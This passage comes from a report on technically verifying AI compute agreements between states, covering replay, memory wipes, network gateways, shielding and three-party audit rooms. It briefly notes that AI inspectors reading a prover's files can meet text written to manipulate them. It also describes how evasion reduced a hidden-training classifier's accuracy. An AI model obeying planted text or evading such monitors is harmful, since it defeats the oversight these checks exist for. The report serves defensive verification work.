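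All these results are for inference, meaning running a finished model. Training is harder to reproduce because some of its standard routines add numbers in a random order. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer them. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A System Overview* objects that each training step also depends on all the earlier ones, so the verifier cannot check a sample without a lot of computation. This seems too strong, because if the prover saves copies of the model during training, the verifier can start from one copy and rerun the steps to the next. The verifier would still need a way to recognise faked records.

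### Filling the memory

A memory challenge tests the machine directly, whereas replay and accounting both start from the prover's declarations. The verifier has the prover fill a device's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the answers. If the memory is full of random data, it has no room for a forbidden model.

*Memory Wipes* describes the first tests by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Filling a rack's 500 terabytes of storage from outside would take two to three hours over a standard 400-gigabit link, so Amodo's machines generate the data themselves from a short seed. Each value is a hash of several earlier ones, and recreating a missing value takes a long chain of hashes. This is meant to prevent a machine from leaving its memory empty and computing values on demand. The processor in the tests could compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond,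 the assumed time limit, so Amodo built chains in which a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes to recreate.

This protection is expensive, because the machine computes many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB took about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold, or 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections reduced the time greatly. The results so far are:

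- On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and an attached disk.
- From speeds measured on an H200 GPU and its host processor, Amodo estimates 43 minutes for the memory of one compute tray in NVIDIA's GB200 system.
- The tray's disks could take more than 24 hours. A test disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full write.

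Amodo had to correct its first published figures because they left out part of the security requirement. It also had not yet calculated how long the questioning would take.

A 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of a tray's working time if run daily, and 0.4% if run weekly. The operating system and drivers have to stay in memory during the wipe, but Amodo expects them to need less than 1 GiB. That space might hold a model with half a billion parameters, but not a frontier model. Disks are a larger gap, because a wipe that skips them leaves plenty of room for a hidden copy. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

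### Telling one server's memory from another's

A memory wipe proves little if the machine can fetch the right answers from a neighbouring server. Timing should help detect this, because local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Cankaya expects timing noise of tens to a few hundred nanoseconds on a carefully tuned connection, so the delay should stand out. But he knows of no demonstration, at any level of a data-centre network, that a timing probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier schemes put the probe next to the memory or inside the same machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores related tests for judging how heavily a GPU is in use when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host. One of these tests distinguishes the GPU's own memory from memory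 elsewhere.

Amodo's assumed limit of a millisecond stops a machine from recomputing a missing value, but leaves enough time to fetch it from another server, which takes at most 1/500 of that time. Until somebody demonstrates much tighter timing, the verifier has to wipe all the connected machines at once or physically disconnect them. Amodo also says that the whole system must be wiped simultaneously for this reason.

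A memory wipe also gives evidence about the memory's contents at only one moment. Afterwards the prover must reload its models, and if every route into the machine passes through a network tap, the verifier gets a commitment to whatever the prover loads.

### AI inspectors

A large data centre produces too many of these measurements for people to interpret. Cankaya reports that Hausenloy and Li built an inspector for this task from Claude, Anthropic's language model. It reads a record of a GPU's power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature, and returns a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, it classified work as training or inference and estimated the size of the model. Cankaya's description gives no accuracy figures or details of the test, so it is evidence that such a tool can be built, but not that it works well.

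*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a harder test of a simpler classifier. The classifier recognises training from readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already produce, taken once a second according to *Open Telemetry as a First Metrological Layer*, a LessWrong post. Rahman and Tajdari used nine GPU models from four generations and ran five rounds in which they tried to evade the classifier and then improved it, with 20 families of evasion in all. It was right 98.2% of the time over the whole collection, but under adversarial conditions its accuracy ranged from 43%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 87%. A verifier should plan around the adversarial range, because a cheating prover will choose a workload that looks innocent.

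Even 98.2% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If the verifier classified one reading per hour from each of 10,000 chips, an error rate of 1.8% would mean more than 4,000 mistakes a day. The LessWrong critic argues that a cheater could exploit this by staying within the normal range of errors until the verifier learned to ignore its inspector. This is a good reason not to accuse anyone on an inspector's verdict alone, but the verifier could still use the verdict to choose which records to replay. The final check for the two states' rule needs no judgement, since a replayed model is either on the approved list or not. The objection is more serious for rules about what people use a model for, where no exact test exists.

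An inspector that reads the prover's files may encounter text written to manipulate it, and its answers could leak secrets. Cankaya cites a design called Agentic Witnessing that limits its AI auditor to four answers: true, false, unsure and error.

### Which signals are independent

Built-in GPU readings are convenient, but they reach the verifier through the prover's software. The Manifund project proposal *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* acknowledges that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries and the operating system could let an evader insert false readings. It would use separate hardware sensors instead.

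| Evidence | Source of the data | What it takes from the prover |
|---|---|---|
| External power meter | The verifier's sensor | The declared work to subtract, and perhaps the conversion from watts to work |
| Built-in GPU readings | The prover's chips and software | Everything |
| Replay | Records that the prover stores and a tap has hashed | The logged settings |
| Memory challenge | The verifier's seed and clock | A true account of how much memory there is |
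| AI inspector | Any of the above | Whatever its inputs take |

An AI inspector therefore adds no independent source of evidence. If it reads the built-in telemetry, a prover that can falsify those readings fools both the inspector and any classifier that uses them. If it reads the power meter instead, it inherits the meter's errors.

The power meter and replay use different equipment, but neither is a complete check on its own. Replay can confirm that declared work is real but never tests undeclared jobs, while power accounting can show that something is missing without identifying it. Harack and colleagues would call this compound verification, so the verifier can't multiply the two miss rates. The memory challenge comes closest to a separate check because it doesn't depend on the declared work. It is less independent if one device serves as both network tap and memory probe, as Cankaya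 suggests to save money.

Suppose the prover in the first example secretly uses the equivalent of 300 chips, less than the accounting error of 400. Every declared result passes replay, and the power figures look normal. An unannounced memory wipe would still erase the forbidden model from the machines. To keep using it, the prover would have to reload it over a monitored link or keep a copy somewhere the wipe didn't reach. Each additional signal leaves the prover fewer ways to hide the work, even when no single signal can identify it.

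Engineers have begun to combine these methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot with network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s, and is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. Lucid Computing, a startup, has installed instruments on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

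Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes three parts of the work around the algorithms as "not on track": the security of the computers that do the replay, physical security, and the checks that taps are properly installed. Attack tests on replay have not started. Lucid wants a complete system in a working data centre, with a paid team trying to break it, within 18 months.

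## A network gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides

Replay can only test records that a network tap has hashed, and neither state can trust a tap that the other built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device to avoid this problem. It combines several small devices, some belonging to the prover and some to the verifier, that check one another's output, so no chip in it needs to be trusted by both sides.

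The gateway sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Customers' requests reach the building encrypted, and the prover's equipment decrypts them before they go to the AI chips. The gateway is placed just after this decryption, where the traffic is readable. If the prover also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted traffic and the prover keeps the keys for later checks.

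The traffic through the gateway is light enough to record in full. A data centre with 100,000 chips might produce 200 million tokens a second. Even if each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes, as in some services that display an answer word by word, the total is about 40 gigabytes a second. The chips exchange far more data among themselves, so taps inside the building would probably have to sample it.

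### Copying light with fused glass

The two sides check each other through passive optical splitters. Data travel through a glass fibre as pulses of light, and the simplest splitter is two fibres fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Both outputs carry the same pulses, each dimmer than the original. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the observer from sending anything back. Each side can therefore read what the other's device sends but cannot change it.

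A splitter contains no transistors or software, so it can't choose what to copy. Cankaya adds in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that it is easy to inspect because glass is transparent. Either side could also take one to a laboratory at short notice if the parts were easy to replace. The shared parts here are much simpler than the shared electronic instrument in the UK–Norway Initiative, where both countries had to understand every component.

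### Cleaning the headers

When an approved model answers a customer, the answer leaves in packets. Each packet has a payload, which contains part of the answer, and headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information. The verifier can check the payload later by replaying the computation. But the sending computer chooses the values of some header fields freely, so replay can't reproduce them, and the prover could hide information in them.

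The packet first reaches an active warden, a device that overwrites these fields. It fills unused space with zeros. Other fields have to be unpredictable, such as the initial sequence number, from which a computer starts counting the data it sends. An outsider who guessed this number might be able to hijack the connection, so the warden replaces it with a random one.

The warden also has to keep the connection working. If the server started counting at 5,000 and the warden changes this to 812,000, the warden must add 807,000 to all the server's later sequence numbers and subtract the same amount from the acknowledgements that the customer's computer sends back. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

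Engineers have built active wardens before, but only for a single owner. In this design, neither side has to trust the warden, so it matters less who supplies it. Each side has its own checking device, which receives a copy of the warden's output through a splitter and can detect a wrong number in any field.

### A coin flip between rivals

Whoever chose the random numbers could hide information in them too. The two checking devices therefore produce them together, with a coin-flip protocol:

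1. Each device picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it, which commits it to that number.
2. Once both have received a hash, they reveal their numbers.
3. Each device checks the other's number against the hash.
4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. If the prover always picked 1011 but the verifier picked at random, all 16 possible results would still be equally likely, so one honest device is enough to make the result random. As in Myst's key generation, the commitments prevent either side from choosing its number after learning the other's. The numbers used in practice are much longer than four bits, so nobody can find a committed number by hashing every possibility.

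The side that reveals last still learns the result first, and could fake a breakdown if it didn't like that result, though frequent breakdowns would look suspicious. The devices can also commit to long lists of numbers in advance, which the warden then uses in a fixed order, so it doesn't have to wait for a coin flip whenever a packet arrives.

### Timing, hashing and delivery

The timing of packets and slight variations in the light could also carry hidden information. The warden therefore holds packets briefly, say for 10 milliseconds, and sends them on a fixed schedule with its own laser. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can deliver up to 625,000 small packets in that time, so their order could carry information as well. To prevent this, the warden would fix how many packets each connection sends in each period and the order in which connections take turns. Customers would hardly notice the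 delay, since a model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce a token.

Both checking devices can confirm that the warden keeps to the schedule. But if the prover had sabotaged the warden, the warden's laser might vary the light in a way that ordinary receivers miss. The verifier could guard against this by owning the last device that receives the signal and retransmits it as fresh light. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes this defence.

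The payload also goes to the verifier's hash processor, which computes one hash for each group of packets. The two sides agree on the size of the group. Suppose it is 150 packets with one token in each, and the model writes an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover records which tokens the hash covers so that it can supply the right data if the verifier challenges it.

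Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to replay at each challenge. Very small groups are unsafe for the prover because the verifier could work out the tokens by guessing. If a hash covered only one token in a predictable message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens to find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could test about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to identify a meaningful sequence of almost seven tokens if each has about 1,000 likely values. A sequence of ten would take the same chip up to two billion months. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or covering more packets with each hash.

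With 100 packets per hash, the verifier would have to store about 2 petabytes of hashes a year for the 100,000 chips. The prover would have to keep the payloads, at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for these would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

Each hash then leaves through a second re-timing device, which belongs to the prover. It turns the light into an electrical signal and back, so that the verifier's processor can't send extra information in the timing or colour of the pulses. Splitters after this device send copies of the hash to both sides. The prover compares its copy with a hash it computed from its own record of the traffic. The verifier's processor compares its copy with the hash it sent, to check that the prover's device has not changed it. The verifier receives only the hash.

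Both sides record when the hash arrives. In his working paper, Cankaya explains that the tap doesn't add a timestamp because nobody could verify its last digits, which might contain hidden information.

The gateway doesn't check whether the packet complies with the agreement. It would let through an answer from a forbidden model, and the verifier could discover this only by challenging the hash later.

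### If one side's devices are compromised

The design assumes that each side may use its own devices to cheat. If the prover's re-timing device alters a hash, the verifier's processor detects the change. If the verifier's processor sends part of a customer's message in place of a hash, the prover detects it. Neither side can control the result of the coin flip by choosing its numbers dishonestly.

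A splitter can reveal a leak but can't stop it. A standard hash is 256 bits long, so a false one could contain an entire encryption key, and the prover might notice only after the key had leaked. The prover could have its re-timing device hold each hash until it has been checked. But the verifier's processor could then produce wrong hashes on purpose, and each interruption would reveal one bit to the verifier. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

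It is more serious if one side secretly gains control of the other's devices.

| Who controls the devices | The verifier's evidence | The prover's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Each side controls only its own | Protected | Protected, apart from small leaks through faults |
| The prover also controls the verifier's | Unreliable, as the prover can commit to invented traffic | Protected |
| The verifier also controls the prover's | Protected | Exposed, as nothing checks what the hash processor sends |
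| An outsider controls both sides' | Unreliable | Exposed |

In the second row, the prover could send a forbidden model's answers to its users while the gateway hashed innocuous traffic. The prover would still have to generate traffic that passed replay, for example by running an approved model on other questions. This would take extra computing, which power measurements might reveal.

The gateway therefore replaces a single root of trust that both sides must accept with two, one for each side. This removes the political problem of finding a chip that both rivals trust, but each side still depends on its own devices. Honest devices on the prover's side protect its secrets but do not keep the verifier's evidence reliable.

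The verifier can gain more assurance by using several hash processors. Cankaya recommends building taps from separate minimal devices with different supply chains and comparing their hashes. As with Signal's three kinds of enclave, this helps only to the extent that the processors don't share flaws.

When two processors disagree, an alarm has to alert someone. A prover that could silence the alarm would gain almost as much as by controlling the processors. Cankaya lists as an open question what kind of alarm would be secure enough against a hostile state.

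### What the gateway leaves open

The largest remaining gap is in the payload. A replay that tolerates rounding differences sometimes has to accept more than one possible token. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate on earlier tests of a Qwen model, in which less than 0.5% of the information a token could carry remained unverifiable. A token from this model could carry about 17 bits, so the gap is roughly 0.1 bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, the worst case is

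200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits a second

This assumes that every chip works at full speed and that the prover controls all the outputs. Real data centres would probably fall well below it, but a verifier can't count on that.

Exact replay would bring the gap close to zero, because only one token would be acceptable at each step. If the verifier could replay 99% of tokens exactly and had to tolerate differences in the rest, the worst case would fall to 0.4 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the warden choose each token. The AI chips would send the warden about 50 candidates with their scores, and the warden would add just enough noise to hide the rounding differences before choosing one. This would add only microseconds per token, but a warden that helps run the model would be harder to check than one that only rewrites headers.

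Payloads may also contain values that replay can't reproduce, such as exact times or chip temperatures. The agreement would have to limit these, and because the gateway has hashed the payloads, the verifier could check later that they stayed within the limits.

The other gaps are much smaller. When a machine breaks down in the middle of an answer, the verifier can't tell whether the failure was genuine. From failure rates in Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 chips, which could hide roughly a kilobit of data a day. Opening and closing connections leaves room for a little more. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the hidden capacity of a well-constrained tap at very roughly 100 bits a second. He says this figure needs testing against real traffic, and calls it the most important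 unknown in judging whether taps at the edge of the data centre are enough on their own.

The gateway doesn't limit information hidden in incoming traffic, because customers can write whatever they like and rewriting their messages might change the meaning. As Cankaya acknowledges, the prover can therefore still start and run undeclared work, and the gateway only restricts how much of the result gets out. It gives the least protection when even a very small output would matter, a case he leaves to future research. The verifier also needs evidence about the computing itself, such as power measurements and memory wipes.

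### How far trust rests on physics

Cankaya argues that the design requires trust only "in physics and basic cryptography". This is a fair description of the parts both sides share. The physics of a fused fibre is well understood, and neither side can change a number in the coin flip after committing to it.

But each side also needs electronics that it trusts, even if the other side doesn't. A splitter only copies light, and a receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn that light into bits. Cankaya writes that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country has to trust them. The United States or China might manage this, but a smaller state would probably have to rely on an ally's chips.

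The design also assumes that no other path leads out of the building. If the prover has a hidden cable or radio link, the gateway can work perfectly and record none of the traffic that matters. MIRI examines how to prevent this in data centres that already exist. It aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second, since blocking it completely would cost far more. The reasoning comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information that a channel can carry:

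C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The verifier can reduce S with shielding and increase N with jamming. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies, but AI racks need openings for air, power, cooling water and optical cables, which make this much harder.

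MIRI's example surrounds each group of eight racks with several defences:

- A sheet-metal enclosure blocks radio signals and sound, and every opening has at least two right-angled bends.
- Jammers produce noise that the prover can't predict. The verifier's sensors know the noise and can subtract it, so they can still detect a hidden signal.
- Filters on the power cables block most unwanted signals.
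- Cooling water falls through the air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts any signal travelling through the water or the pipes.
- A sheet of tempered glass under each rack shatters if somebody drills through it from below.
- Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections protect all of these from tampering.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Power filters are probably among the largest costs, and the estimate excludes guards and inspectors. Inspection can be much more expensive than shielding, since taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If one rack in ten contained a forbidden device, a sample of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one such rack. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%. MIRI isn't sure whether inspectors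 could find a device that a manufacturer had hidden deep inside a component.

These figures come from a three-week study of the literature, and nobody has built the example. MIRI expects that states would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on it.

Better shielding would also achieve little while the gap in the payload remains. At 0.1 bits per token, the outputs of eight 72-chip racks (576 chips) could hide about 115 kilobits a second. This is more than ten times what MIRI would allow through the walls, so exact replay deserves attention before the most expensive shielding.

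The perimeter is a dependency that the gateway shares with most of the other technical layers. The same guards and inspectors would protect the splitters, the power meters and the computers that audit the records. A prover that corrupted them might be able to run a hidden cable, tamper with a meter and replace a hash processor. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the prover has an undetected path around the gateway, and a 5% chance that it can subvert any one hash processor. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one route is open to the prover is

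1 − 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

It falls to 3.2% with two independent hash processors and to 3.0% with three. The verifier would do better to spend money on the perimeter than on a third processor.

A perimeter also protects only the data centres the verifier knows about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online forum version of Cankaya's working paper, objects that the two sides would still need a chip-tracking system that both trust. Cankaya agrees that this problem is very important but leaves it out of his design because he thinks its solutions are more political than technical.

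### What engineers have built

The complete gateway exists only as a specification and a Python simulation. The simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. It was never meant to run at full speed, and faster versions of most of the gateway's parts exist.

| Part | Current state |
|---|---|
| Splitters and isolators | On sale |
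| Taps that record traffic | In use, for example 60 devices at the German stock exchange |
| Fast hashing | Researchers have designed suitable circuits, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Active warden | Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable network switch, for a single owner |
| Checks between the two sides' devices | Simulation only |
| Secure alarm when devices disagree | Open question |
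| Shielded perimeter | Example design |

The stock exchange's taps use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This makes sabotage at the factory harder, because the saboteur doesn't know what the circuits will be. For the same reason, Cankaya would prefer a warden implemented on an FPGA to one built from a network switch, but nobody has made an FPGA warden yet.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that the tap hardware for a $9.3 billion data centre would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of that sum, even if traffic were 100 times heavier than expected. Reliability could matter more to the prover, because all outside traffic has to pass through the gateway. In his example, a group of 256 chips earns about $100,000 a day, and a broken gateway would cut it off from its customers.

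Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, with one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the records. This would test whether the devices can check one another at full speed, but not whether the design could withstand a state that controls the building. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet settled how to install the taps securely or power them. If the prover supplies the electricity, one switch could turn off every tap in the building. The verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, but would have no record of what the chips did until the hashes resumed.

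## Three mutually distrusting computers that audit the evidence

The gateway gives the verifier hashes and leaves the traffic with the prover. To check whether an approved model produced that traffic, a computer has to read it and rerun the model, which means handling the weights and customers' messages. In the RAND plan, the verifier supplies these computers and the prover controls what leaves them. Cankaya adds computers that the prover trusts. In his auditing environment, the prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster with its own hardware, software and supply chain. All three clusters receive the same data and do the same work, and no result leaves the room unless their results match.

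The room is inside the prover's data centre, so confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It could be as small as three server racks, but it needs better shielding than the AI chips because the verifier's own machines in the room hold the model weights and private messages. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter, whereas a prover can't get much useful work out of the AI chips through a hidden channel of a few kilobits a second.

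### One challenge, from request to verdict

Suppose the verifier wants to check some of last Tuesday's traffic. Each hash covers a fixed group of packets and may start in the middle of an answer, so the verifier picks a run of hashes long enough to contain at least one whole answer. The challenge then goes through seven steps:

1. The verifier sends its choice over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover monitors the fibre through splitters and would notice any light coming back.
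2. The prover supplies the recorded traffic, a manifest describing its contents, and the settings for rerunning the work. Splitters send the same copy to all three computers.
3. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and reassembles the packets into requests and answers.
4. Each computer reruns the declared model and compares the output with the record.
5. Each computer checks whether the model is on the approved list and applies any other agreed test.
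6. The computers compare their verdicts.
7. If they agree, the result leaves through the prover's re-timing device, and both sides receive a copy. A clean result may contain only the challenged hashes, while a bad one may point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The process stops early if the prover fails to produce data that match the hashes. It also stops, and an investigation begins, if the rerun gives a different output or the three computers disagree.

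The verifier can repeat a challenge later with better software, so a prover that disguises a workload has to anticipate what future software will detect. This works only while the prover keeps the data, so deleting private conversations after a few days, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would weaken it.

### A small instructor and a fast executor

A computer that can rerun a modern AI model is too complex for even its owner to secure fully. Cankaya therefore divides each party's equipment into an instructor and an executor. The instructor is a very small device that hashes, compares, manages memory and checks that both states have signed any software before it runs. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that a device this simple works correctly. The executor is an ordinary AI server that does the heavy computing, and its owner doesn't have to trust it.

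Suppose the prover declares that an approved model processed a certain text, and supplies a short fingerprint of the model's internal values as evidence. The instructor gives the executor the model and the text but withholds the fingerprint. The executor runs the model and returns its own values, which the instructor compares with the fingerprint. Withholding the fingerprint prevents a sabotaged executor from copying the expected answer, so it has to run the model to produce a match.

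This protection fails if the expected answer reaches the executor by another route. The prover supplies the inputs, and the fingerprints in DiFR take up at most 30 bytes per token, so a little unused space in a settings file might be enough to hide one. To prevent this, the instructor would have to pass on only data that fits a strict format.

The split makes it less dangerous for all three parties to use executors from the same maker. If NVIDIA's chips had a hidden flaw, the prover could use it to spoil the reruns, but could not easily make them match a false claim. A flaw shared by the instructors would be much worse, because they decide whether the results match.

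### What one or two compromised computers can do

One compromised computer can stop a result from leaving by disagreeing with the others. It can also leak a little information by choosing which results to block. It can't forge a verdict, because the other two would have to reach the same false result.

The effect of compromising two computers depends on which two they are and who controls them.

| Compromised computers | What they can do | What they can't do |
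|---|---|---|
| Any one | Block results; leak a little through deliberate faults | Forge an agreed verdict |
| The prover's and the third party's, working for the prover | Block results | Clear a forbidden workload, because the verifier's computer disagrees |
| The verifier's and the third party's, working for the prover | Clear a forbidden workload, because the prover's own computer will agree | Alter the hashes that the verifier already holds |
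| The verifier's and the third party's, working for the verifier | Block results; leak a little through deliberate faults | Hide secrets in an agreed result, because the prover's computer disagrees |

The verifier should therefore assume that the prover's computer will support any false claim the prover makes, which leaves two computers that might expose it. If the prover has an independent 5% chance of subverting each of these, the chance of a forged verdict is 0.25%. That is twenty times what it would be if the prover had to subvert all three computers separately. Without the third party's computer, the chance would be 5%.

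The third party is useful only if it is independent of both states. An American ally might satisfy the United States but not China. The third party's computer also gives a spy one more machine to attack, since all three computers handle the real data.

The three computers also share some equipment. One device has to produce the input signal before the splitters copy it, and Cankaya has not settled how to secure this device, supply the room with power or install the computers. If all three run the same screening program, a prover that can fool it will fool all three computers. Separately written programs would help, though the Knight–Leveson experiment suggests that they may share some mistakes.

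The states also have to decide how many rooms to build. With a room in every data centre, no data would leave the building, but there would be many places to guard. Harack and colleagues propose using one data centre that both sides have verified. A single site would be easier to protect, but confidential data would have to travel there.

### Earlier systems that hold back output

Cankaya cites several earlier systems that release output only after a comparison. N-variant systems run different versions of a program and withhold the output until their results match. An attacker needs a single input that defeats every version at once. Because only the software differs, this doesn't protect against a flaw in hardware that all the versions use.

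SAFER PATH was designed for hardware that may contain Trojans. A small trusted device distributes a program's work among many untrusted commercial processors. The design calls for processors of different kinds, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it demonstrated the arrangement without testing whether different processors would avoid a shared flaw.

In TrustGuard, a simple chip called the sentry sits between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The untrusted processor does the complicated work of scheduling instructions and managing memory. The sentry repeats the arithmetic, uses cryptographic codes to check that nobody has altered the memory, and holds back output until everything it depends on has passed these checks. The prototype's design took only 3,543 lines of code, few enough that it may be possible to prove mathematically that it is correct.

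TrustGuard relies on one trusted sentry, which suits a single owner but not two rivals. Cankaya's room instead has an instructor for each party, and each instructor uses its own memory. TrustGuard's developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype on an FPGA, while the three-party room is still a proposal. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that Cankaya reviewed, adds at his request that many pieces still need extensive work.

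### How many records to check

The room can check only a small sample of the records. If a fraction p of them contain violations, a random record is clean with chance 1 − p, and n random records are all clean with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks and a violation rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 95%, as with the altered chips in Petrie's fleet. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a large data centre as for a small one.

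The formula assumes that the verifier chooses at random, that the records are complete, and that every check detects a violation if there is one. If each check independently has only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, p/2 replaces p. The table adds this case to Cankaya's figures.

| Records checked | 1% violations, perfect checks | 1% violations, half caught | 0.1% violations, perfect checks | 0.1% violations, half caught |
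|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% | 78% |

The verifier can make up for such checks by doing twice as many, so it needs about 600 to get back to a 95% chance of detection. This doesn't work if the checks always miss one kind of disguise, since a prover that knows the disguise can use it every time. If there is a 50% chance that the prover has found one, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50%, however many checks the verifier does.

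A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Cankaya's draft suspects that the prover could manipulate the system because it seems to control the sampling rules, the grouping of packets, the fault budget and the link between hashes and workloads. The prover can't steer a random choice among hashes the verifier already holds, but it writes the manifest and could label forbidden answers as file downloads. A verifier that sampled only traffic labelled as answers would never find them. It could sample all the hashes, but if only one in ten covers an answer, it would need ten times as many challenges to check the same number of answers. As a compromise, the verifier could aim most challenges at traffic labelled as answers and use the rest to test the labels.

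Sampling is still poor at detecting small violations. In Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 GPUs, which handles about 17 billion requests a day, a violation rate of 1% would be 170 million requests. The verifier would need about 51 million checks to be 95% confident that no more than 1,000 requests in a day were forbidden. Sampling is therefore better suited to catching violations that need a lot of computing than those in which a few answers are enough to cause harm.

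### When the computers disagree

A disagreement between the computers, like a mismatched hash, may come from an error or from sabotage. Repeating the challenge helps identify the cause, since a random error is unlikely to recur and a software bug probably will. However, a saboteur can imitate either kind of error.

If the disagreement persists, the computers can run a binary search for the first step where their results differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. If that step is simple enough, the instructors can redo it themselves without trusting any executor. This way of resolving disputes is called refereed delegation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the method needs computations that always give the same result and an honest party with access to the weights. The search can show which machine made the mistake, but not whether the mistake was deliberate.

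As at the gateway, Cankaya wants the two states to agree on a limit on faults, called a fault budget. Suppose the room handles 300 challenges a day and honest machines disagree on one in 10,000, or about 11 a year. If the budget is 20 a year and the faults are independent, honest machines would exceed it only about once in 200 years. But in an ordinary year, a saboteur could add nine deliberate faults without exceeding the budget.

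The prover could use these nine faults to block verdicts that would expose it. To prevent this, the verifier should keep a blocked challenge open and repeat it, on replacement machines if necessary. The prover can't change data that the hashes have fixed, so each fault only delays the verdict.

The verifier could use deliberate faults to learn secrets. Cankaya counts one leaked bit per fault, but this seems too low if the verifier can see which challenges failed. There are about 2¹³² ways to place nine faults among the year's 109,500 challenges, so their positions could convey up to 132 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Accidental faults would garble some of the message. If the room released one combined result a day, the limit would fall to about 58 bits, far more than the few bits that worry Cankaya. The states would need more reliable machines and a smaller fault budget.

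Cankaya leaves out the details of his escalation procedure because he considers them partly political. If the machines in the room disagree, the states could agree to repeat the challenge, then replace the machines, then search for the first step where the machines differ, and then let engineers from both sides examine the faulty one. Even that might not show whether the fault was deliberate. A LessWrong reader objects that the false-alarm rate is a technical property of the detector and limits what any procedure can establish. The objection is sound, and it is a reason to measure the rate in a test room before negotiating the budget.

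### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a room

Cankaya's alternative is for the prover to send zero-knowledge proofs. Formally, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is a public computation, x is its public input and y its public output. In the two-state example, w would include the weights and the customer's messages. The proof would show that they match the hashes the verifier holds, and that the approved model gives the recorded answer. The verifier could check this on its own computer at home, and none of its machines would have to handle the prover's data.

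*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that proofs usually take little computation to check but a lot to produce. Cankaya's estimates use zkLLM, which takes 803 seconds per proof. At this speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 300 would take nearly three days.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg gives the figures for his own system, Sable, and describes what each system's proofs cover.

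| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
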